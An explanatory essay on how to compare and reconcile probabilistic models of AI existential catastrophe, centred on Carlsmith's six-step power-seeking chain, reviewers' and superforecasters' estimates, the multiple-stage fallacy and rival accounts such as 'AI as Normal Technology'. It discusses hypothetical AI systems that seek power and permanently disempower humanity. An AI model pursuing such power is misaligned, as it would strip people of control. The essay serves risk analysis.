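# Reconciling AI catastrophe models that use different variables and causal stories

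## What makes two models of AI catastrophe incompatible?

A model of AI catastrophe describes how artificial intelligence might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most models split the catastrophe into smaller events, and many assign a probability to each. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams the routes by which an AI that keeps improving itself could seize control from humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies the probabilities of six successive steps to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend.

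80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Two people can give different percentages because they disagree about how likely the same event is, but also because they have different events in mind or assume different links between the events. In the latter cases, their disagreement isn't about a single number.

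### Chains and networks

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B happens supposing that A has happened. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). If half of all days are cloudy, and a fifth of all days are both cloudy and rainy, the probability of rain given cloud is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. Rearranging the formula gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which extends to any number of events. A conditional chain is an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

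An analyst, Ada, has a model with three variables (quantities or events that a model represents): whether developers race each other, whether someone deploys misaligned systems (AI systems whose objectives conflict with what people want), and whether a catastrophe follows. For illustration, suppose she gives a race a 50% probability. She gives the deployment of misaligned systems a 40% probability if there is a race and 20% if there isn't. She gives catastrophe a 20% probability if such systems are deployed, whether or not there is a race, and zero if they aren't.

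The chain through all three steps comes to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%. Ada also thinks misaligned systems might be deployed without a race, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% and brings her estimate of the risk to 6%. Carlsmith likewise says that the product of his own chain is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

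A Bayesian network keeps both of Ada's routes. It is a graph of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a probability conditional on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network for each of its risk scenarios, partly because the graph makes assumptions about dependence explicit. The glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that such networks are well suited to updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Ada's network has an arrow from race to deployment and another from deployment to catastrophe. It uses five probabilities, one for the race, two for deployment and two for catastrophe.

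*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes limitations of this format. A graph without cycles cannot represent feedback unless modellers extend it, so Ada has no direct way to show an accident that frightens developers out of racing. The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values.

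A model's structure consists of its variables and the dependencies between them. People choose this structure before they enter any numbers. Jackson and colleagues call these choices the model's architecture and warn that when several groups model the same scenario with different architectures, comparing the outputs becomes a separate problem.

### Four mismatches behind a percentage

The simplest mismatch is between models that have the same structure but different probabilities. Ben accepts Ada's three variables and both her arrows, but he gives catastrophe a 2% chance once misaligned systems are deployed, while she gives it 20%. His total is 0.6%, a tenth of hers. The whole difference comes from one row of one table, so Ada and Ben can look for evidence about that row.

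Cleo's total is 6%, the same as Ada's, but the causal arrows in her model are different. She thinks the chance that someone deploys misaligned systems is 30% with or without a race, but that a race makes the response to such a deployment less effective. After a misaligned deployment, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% with a race and 10% without. With a 50% chance of a race, her total is 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 6%. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that Ada and Cleo agree. Now suppose a government can either end the race or impose a testing regime that holds the chance of a misaligned deployment at 18%, whatever the developers do.

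| | Neither policy | End the race | Testing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Cleo | 6% | 3% | 3.6% |

Ada should prefer the testing and Cleo should prefer to end the race.

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) discuss a similar case, in which an aid agency asks two experts about famine. Both experts use the variables rainfall, political conflict, crop yield and famine, but one holds that conflict affects famine only through crop yield, and the other that it affects famine directly. Alrajeh and colleagues merge two causal models only if they are compatible. Roughly, this requires that for each shared variable, one model "dominates" the other, meaning that the two agree on how that variable depends on the other shared ones, though the dominant model may include intermediate steps that the other omits. The famine models are incompatible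 because they disagree about how famine depends on conflict and crop yield, which both models include. Alrajeh and colleagues restrict merging in this way because Bradley, Dietrich and List had proved that no procedure for merging causal models satisfies every condition on a list of seemingly reasonable ones. They also drop one of those conditions, which they think unreasonable anyway.

Their method also assumes that experts who use the same variable are referring to the same phenomenon, which is often untrue in debates about AI. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that people who disagree about one of his premises "may not have the same thing in mind". Even careful authors often make claims that are similar but not the same. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its claims with Carlsmith's premises in a table and notes that the two lists are closely related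 but not identical. Carlsmith's third premise is that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. The review's corresponding claim, labelled "misalignment", is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. A reader could think the review's claim nearly certain and doubt Carlsmith's. If one survey asked about Carlsmith's premise, another asked about the review's claim, and someone grouped both sets of answers under "misalignment", the differences between them would be partly due to the wording.

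In the last kind of mismatch, one model contains a variable that the other lacks. Dora worries that firms and governments will hand one decision after another to AI systems that do exactly as their owners ask, until people in general no longer control anything. Her model has a variable for how much people delegate but none for misaligned systems, while Ada's has a variable for misaligned systems but none for delegation.

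The gap is widest when one party doesn't use causal steps at all. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dora all take an inside view, which means they reason from the causal steps of the case. Someone taking an outside view reasons from similar past cases, or from how reliable arguments of a given type have generally been. Carlsmith reports two outside-view doubts about his own chain. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as his generally turn out wrong, and he notes that the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it. Neither doubt belongs to any one of his six steps. He says he tried to fold them "hazily" into his numbers, so a reader who wants to give them more weight can't tell which number to lower.

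### Three answers that are not the same

Suppose a survey splits AI catastrophe into two steps, "someone deploys misaligned systems" and then "catastrophe follows", with a cell for the probability of each. Three respondents are reluctant to fill in the first cell.

One writes zero. He understands the event and rules it out, so the product is zero, and zero is what he believes about this route. The table can hold his answer. (It does leave the second cell empty. The probability of catastrophe given an event with probability zero would require a division by zero.)

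Another respondent objects that the step is badly defined. "Misaligned" could cover a system that gives slightly slanted advice, or only one that would take power if it could. She would put 95% on the loose reading and 10% on the strict one. Until somebody fixes the wording, the step doesn't specify an event to which she could assign a probability, and the average of her two numbers, 52.5%, would not be the probability of any particular event.

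Dora replies that her model has no step for deploying misaligned systems. She could probably still estimate its probability if pressed, since people usually can when an event is clearly defined and they understand it. Suppose she says 20%. She also thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether or not anyone deploys misaligned systems, because in her model catastrophe comes from delegation. The chain gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, but Dora believes 10%. The missing 8 percentage points (0.8 × 0.1) are catastrophes in worlds where nobody deploys misaligned systems, which the chain leaves out. Entering 0% for deployment would reduce the total to zero, while entering 100% would produce the right total but misreport how likely she thinks deployment is. A network that included the case of no misaligned deployment could represent her total, but it would still lack delegation, the one variable she thinks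 important.

*Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) formalizes a related distinction, between influences an expert examined and rejected and influences she never examined. It adds to each expert's causal model a record of which variables the expert considered as possible influences on each other variable. In the paper's example, two scientists study a chemical reaction. One finds that the reaction needs the amounts of two reactants to sum to at least 9 in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones. The other studies how one of the reactants forms, ignores the effect of temperature on the reaction itself, and reports a single threshold of 5. If her silence about temperature counted as a finding that it makes no difference, the two would contradict each other. Friedenberg and Halpern instead prefer the account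 of whoever considered more, provided that it can explain what the other observed. It can in this case, because someone working in cool conditions would see a single threshold of 5.

The rule only partly fits Dora and Ada. Each has considered things the other hasn't, and neither has observations of an AI catastrophe for the other to explain.

### The outcome and the date

Anyone comparing estimates should first remove two mismatches that have nothing to do with causal stories. The first is that the estimates are for different outcomes. The tournament figures of 3% and 0.38% are for human extinction. Carlsmith's figure is for existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation, though he invites readers to substitute their own definition. His outcome is broader in one way, because it could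 include a world in which people live on under the permanent control of AI systems, which would not count in the tournament. It is also narrower in another way, because he includes only catastrophes that come from AI systems seeking power, while the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in any way. We therefore can't tell from the definitions alone which figure should be larger.

Forecasts also differ in their deadlines. Carlsmith's is for catastrophe by 2070, the tournament's is for extinction by 2100, and others run to 2200 or beyond. For one person and one outcome, a later deadline can only raise the probability or leave it the same. How far it rises depends on when that person expects the danger. If someone gives 5% for the fifty years from 2020 to 2070 and thinks every year equally dangerous, that implies about 7.9% by 2100 and 16.9% by 2200. But hardly anyone thinks the danger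 is constant. A person who expects it to peak when very capable systems first appear might give almost the same figure for all three dates. If she expects those systems in 2120, she might give close to nothing for the first two dates and a large figure for the third. 80,000 Hours lists a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years among the conclusions from the same interview about the Institute's work, and a forecaster can accept that while giving a very low figure for 2100. Converting a forecast from one date to another therefore requires an assumption that the forecaster never stated, so it is safer to ask again with the date fixed. The choice of date need not change the causal story. Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, and he says that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period.

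### What a reconciliation is for

How closely two models must match depends on why people want to reconcile them. Some want a single probability, perhaps to compare AI with other dangers. For that, the models must cover the same outcome by the same date, but the steps in between can differ. Ada and Dora could each give a total probability. Carlsmith thinks his overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than his separate premises. Whether a combination of such totals is meaningful depends on the rule used to combine them.

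Others want a map of the disagreement. Carlsmith's stated hope was to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, more than to push a number. A map has to record which kind of mismatch causes each disagreement, because the remedies differ. Ben and Ada need evidence about a single conditional probability, while the respondent who could not parse "misaligned" needs a definition before any evidence can help her.

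A third goal, and the one Alrajeh and colleagues have, is to choose a policy. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* also includes interventions that might prevent catastrophe. When experts' models cannot be merged, Alrajeh and colleagues have the policymaker assign each model a probability based on how reliable she thinks its author is, then calculate how likely each intervention is to succeed across all the models. Choosing a policy depends less on each model's overall estimate of risk and more on its causal links. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may give very different figures for expected damage and still rank the available interventions in the same order, in which case the policymaker can act without settling the figures. Ada and Cleo present the opposite problem, since both give her a figure of 6% but she still has to find out what effect a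 race has.

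## What does the power-seeking chain assert, and who declines to use its steps?

Carlsmith's chain is about APS systems, his term for AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to include what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith includes planning and awareness in the definition because he is worried about systems that seek power as a means to some other objective.

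The chain has six premises, and each supposes that all the earlier ones are true.

| Step | What has to be true by 2070, given the earlier steps | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
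| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for high-impact failures is conditional on the first three steps. Carlsmith's overall probability of that much damage from power-seeking AI is 13.5%.

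The two steps at 40% lower the product most. The alignment difficulty step concerns only the circumstances a deployed system would actually meet, and Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems beforehand. He does expect it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of ending human control. He doesn't defend his 65% forecast for timelines in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the final 95%.

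He calls the total unstable. He gets about 1% with low-end answers at every step and about 40% with high-end answers. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that break one of the premises, for example if someone deploys a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Raising the disempowerment step from 40% to 78% would produce 10%, but so would smaller increases at several steps, and readers can't tell which he had in mind.

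### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers to assign probabilities to the premises. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked them to give only a loose sense of their views, on the grounds that even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible". It planned to show their answers to Carlsmith by default so that he could improve the next version.

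The twelve reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Five are above Carlsmith's original 5% and seven are below. The table gives the answers of six reviewers: the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and one anonymous reviewer.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
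|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrive at 2%, but the same news would change their estimates by very different amounts. Wallace's estimate is low mainly because he doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If someone built one next year and his other answers stayed the same, his estimate would rise to about 17%. The anonymous reviewer already expects such systems and counts on society to learn from early accidents, so the same event would raise that estimate only from about 2.3% to 2.5%.

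Thorstad's total is low mostly because his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are 400 and 80 times smaller than Carlsmith's. He wanted more argument for the claim that systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, presents five challenges to the theorems others have offered in support of that claim.

Kokotajlo gave a probability for all six steps of the chain but didn't accept their product as his total. His answers multiply to 44%, and he gives 65%. His objections to the report included a suspicion of multi-step arguments in general, and he also thought that pessimists deserved at least some deference.

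Some reviewers wanted different steps. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, would have made warning shots (accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to end human control) a separate variable. The philosopher Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people give AI systems power voluntarily, which is close to Dora's worry about delegation. A second anonymous reviewer left alignment difficulty blank and complained that the framing omits the correlation between catastrophes from misaligned AI and those from human misuse. Wallace left the catastrophe step blank, and his total of 2% is roughly the product of his other five answers, as if he had written 100%.

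People who borrow the chain also alter it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* adds a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Its claim about power-seeking has no trillion-dollar threshold, so someone could accept that claim and still reject Carlsmith's step on high-impact failures.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the steps as they stand and reached an estimate close to Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later decided he had underestimated the step on high-impact failures and moved to about 4%.

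Lifland used the steps too, but he thinks Carlsmith's framing pushes people towards low estimates. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture a particular system and judge whether it would succeed in taking over. Lifland would have forecasters ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a position in which nobody will deploy a system that takes over. These questions are very different when there are many developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, each would look fairly safe on its own, but the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

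Carlsmith replied that the chance of a good outcome depends on many things his report doesn't cover, including misuse of aligned systems and dangers unrelated to AI. He acknowledged that the report could say more clearly that humanity needs to reach a state in which no one deploys such systems. Lifland answered that forecasters could set the other dangers aside and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe. He also thinks the six premises miss some routes to existential catastrophe from AI, and puts the probability of such a catastrophe by any route at 35–40%.

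### Soares's shorter chain

The highest total came from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* answers a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. This version omits the incentives step, so alignment difficulty is conditional on timelines alone, and merges high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into one step. Carlsmith gives 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for the merged step, or about 4.6% overall. He lowers alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% because he expects fewer dangerous APS systems to look attractive without strong incentives to build them. Soares's figures are 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, and he thinks even that is probably too low.

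Soares also applies the steps to his own category of worrying AI systems "instead of trying to contort my thinking around Joe's". Roughly, it covers systems that can reason long and deeply enough to do things like design nanomachines that kill everyone. He warns that some of the apparent disagreement may come from this substitution. His 85% and Carlsmith's 65% for timelines are therefore not quite estimates of the same event, though definitions would hardly explain the gap between their overall estimates of 77% and 5%.

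Much of the gap comes from what each man expects of warning shots. Carlsmith hopes that people would respond to a costly failure before a worse one happened. Soares thinks that very few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so the world would seldom get a warning. If it did, he expects people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the one from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith countered that the public reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller accidents. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he said, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but thought the scenario too specific to be likely. In a model like Soares's, high-impact failures and disempowerment are nearly the same event. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had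 been thinking about revising his probability of disempowerment to reflect a stronger correlation between the two.

As a check, Soares then answered the original six steps off the cuff. His answers were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His beliefs about AI had not changed between the two calculations, but doubling the number of steps lowered the result by eight percentage points.

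### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also gave Good Judgment, a forecasting company, a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked through the six steps independently in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023. The table compares the median answers from both rounds with Carlsmith's original ones.

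| | Carlsmith | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the answers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters doubted mainly the later steps. Their final answers to the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They thought it quite likely that people would want to build APS systems and would find safe ones much harder to build. But their answers to the remaining steps, given the first three, multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Showing them that AI is advancing quickly or that alignment is hard would mostly support claims they already accept.

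The superforecasters' answers on the catastrophe step, which ranged from 0.1% to 100% in the first round, may not be forecasts in the usual sense. Whether it would be a catastrophe if AI systems permanently disempowered humanity depends partly on what one values, and Carlsmith said this made him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on this step. The results as a whole changed his own estimate only a little.

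The product of the median answers to each step was three times the median total in September 2022 and a fifth of it in May 2023. The median answer to each step can come from a different person, so the product needn't be close to what a typical superforecaster believes. Some individuals' answers didn't multiply to their own totals either. One gave six answers whose product is 0.4% but put the total at 15%. Another wrote "20% or around 0%". Perhaps they had other routes to catastrophe in mind, distrusted the multiplication, or misread a question.

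Good Judgment also asked superforecasters questions outside the chain. Their median forecasts were a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that loss of control over it will lead to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice the chain's total of 1%.

The later deadline could account for the whole difference, but the superforecasters' answers don't show that it does. It would if 42% of the 2.4% risk fell before 2070 and the rest in the following 130 years. Other ways of spreading the risk would produce an even larger gap. If AGI arrived in 2055 and every year until 2200 were equally dangerous, only about a tenth of the risk would come before 2070, and the figure for that date would be 0.25%, well below 1%. No one asked the superforecasters how they would spread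 the risk over time, and the dates aren't the only thing that differs. The chain requires all six premises, while the separate question allows any loss of control. AGI is also a different milestone from APS systems, which the same group thought 80% likely by 2070.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The dispute over the chain's method predates the chain itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. In his account, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), people multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to condition on the earlier stages but don't adjust their estimates enough. They forget that an event can come about in more than one way. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can push the product towards zero.

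Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects its multi-step format. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by answering around 50% at each of n steps, the total will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. Carlsmith's three-step version also gives about 5%, but this is weak evidence against the worry, because he wrote it after getting used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

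Estimating the steps in a chain without fully conditioning on the earlier ones can make the total badly wrong. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. A forecaster who doesn't know which world she is in should give each step 50% on its own. But the multiplication rule requires the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened. If the first step happens, she is probably in the careless world, so she should give the second step 82% and, if that happens too, the third 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives about 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% she would get by using 50% for every step.

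Carlsmith had listed these dangers in his report, and in his replies to Soares he accepts that steps can share a cause. He thinks each argument has a true degree of "conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should capture. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be in the jaws of a shark when lightning strikes requires several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to judge it. When steps share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. His candidates include very rapid AI progress, a general incompetence of civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he doesn't see why the difficulty of alignment should have much to do with when APS systems arrive. He also doubts that routes outside his premises make up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

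Soares's preferred remedy is to build a chain for survival as well. Carlsmith has a "positive" version, in which humanity is fine if any one of six things goes right, and it gives a 95% chance of that outcome. Soares objects that this is the same calculation restated, so it can't correct any bias in the original. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival, though these numbers are an illustration and not his own estimate. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity needs all three. If it had even a 20% chance of surviving without the full set, and were certain to survive with it, the total would rise to 38%.

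The same accusation can therefore be made against pessimists. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* addresses the argument that two dozen things will change between AI failures that people can correct and failures that kill them, so humanity is very unlikely to get through every change safely. This is also a long chain, with survival as its last step. If each change had a 95% chance of going well and they were independent, the chance that all 24 did would be only 29%. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that a list of alternatives can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an outcome look too likely. Ten independent routes to disaster at 7% each give a 52% chance of at least one, but if the true figure for each route is 2%, the total should be 18%. Carlsmith's report adds that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion,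 can hide how many things have to happen.

Knowing that an estimate is biased wouldn't by itself give a better number, and people on the worried side also object to 5% without mentioning the format. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader points out that 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them "an awful lot of confidence". Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has since accused a blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy for reaching a low estimate of the risk in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

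Kaufman thinks that breaking an estimate into stages usually helps. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman points out that businesses use stages whenever they estimate what share of website visitors will buy something, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the share directly. Businesses can at least compare their estimates with actual sales. Yudkowsky's case rested on two examples, and Kaufman says it would take many more to settle whether the method helps or hurts in general.

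## What do rival accounts put in place of those steps?

Skeptics use chains too, and one is longer than Carlsmith's, though it ends with the arrival of a technology rather than a catastrophe. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten conditional probabilities and get 0.4%. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

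Three other accounts don't multiply probabilities. In one, people stay in control of AI while it spreads slowly through the economy. The other two describe catastrophes in which no AI system takes over.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that people have already deployed at scale and that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour.

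| What has to happen by 2043, given the earlier steps | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
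| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest figure, 16%, is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain when they wrote, and they expect it to improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. Hardware would then still be 1,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, so AGI could match the brain on cost only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They are 80% confident that AGI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. Spreading that 80% evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 10% in each tail, gives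 a 20% chance that AGI needs so little. They get 16% by combining probability distributions for software and hardware.

For the last five steps, a war or a depression only has to delay AGI past 2043, not make it impossible. The 5% estimate for depressions is a roughly 10% chance of a severe one in twenty years multiplied by a 50% chance that it would cause such a delay.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The steps would need a geometric mean of 79% for the product to reach 10%. But they deny committing the multiple-stage fallacy. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that their conditional probabilities are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the unconditional ones. In a world close to transformative AGI, they expect people to build chip factories much faster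 than today, but they also expect a greater risk of war and regulation. This answers part of the objection, but the steps could still share a cause that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider unlikely, such as AI that greatly speeds up engineering research. Someone who expects that would raise the probabilities of the steps on cost, robots and chips together.

Their skepticism is mostly about the date. They put the probability of transformative AGI at 0.4% by 2043 but 41% by 2100, and they agree that it could be an existential threat. They also distinguish dangers that require AI to do a great deal of ordinary work from dangers that require a single exceptional feat, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. They say the cost of running the system hardly matters for the second kind. An AI system that outperformed the best military strategists without robots, and cost $1,000 an hour to run,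 could be one of Carlsmith's APS systems and still fall far short of transformative AGI. Their 0.4% therefore can't replace his 65% for timelines, even after adjusting for the different dates.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but there is some early evidence about its assumptions. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, which would pay for about 37 hours of work at $25 an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three co-authors, objected that the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long, that Google hadn't released the code, and that simple operating systems are common student projects. They still thought the project added to the evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. This makes the cost step look easier for programming, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had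 already said that cheap, uneven AGI wouldn't count.

They also expected regulation to become much more likely as AGI came closer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, also from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they have yet to see the US federal government take concrete action, even on measures such as auditing that both sides of the debate support.

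Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the first three steps, which concern software, as certain, the other seven would multiply to only about 10%. To go much higher, they would also have to change their minds about robots, chip production, governments or war.

### Slow diffusion and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

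In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop methods, such as the language models behind chatbots. Companies turn the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Some people begin to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think more capable models will remove the limits on the later stages.

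They restated the argument in September 2025, in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In their view, benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so the long path from a new capability to its effects gives people many chances to intervene. They were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model had persuaded people to agree with them, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. News about adoption is much more relevant to their argument than news about capabilities.

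Some of their evidence shows slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. However, the guide also reports that GPT-5, which chooses between models automatically, dramatically increased the use of thinking models, so a change to the product quickly removed one of the barriers. The figures are also little evidence of how fast firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job.

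Slow adoption does less to support the account's claims about safety. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree with him that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that the risk from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their example is automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and are freely available, but defenders adopted them and made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

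Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control to deal with AI systems that act against their users' wishes. They think people can limit what a system can do without first giving it the right objectives, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also think that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't escape them by improving its own design.

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both halves of the account. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that control is enough without alignment, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

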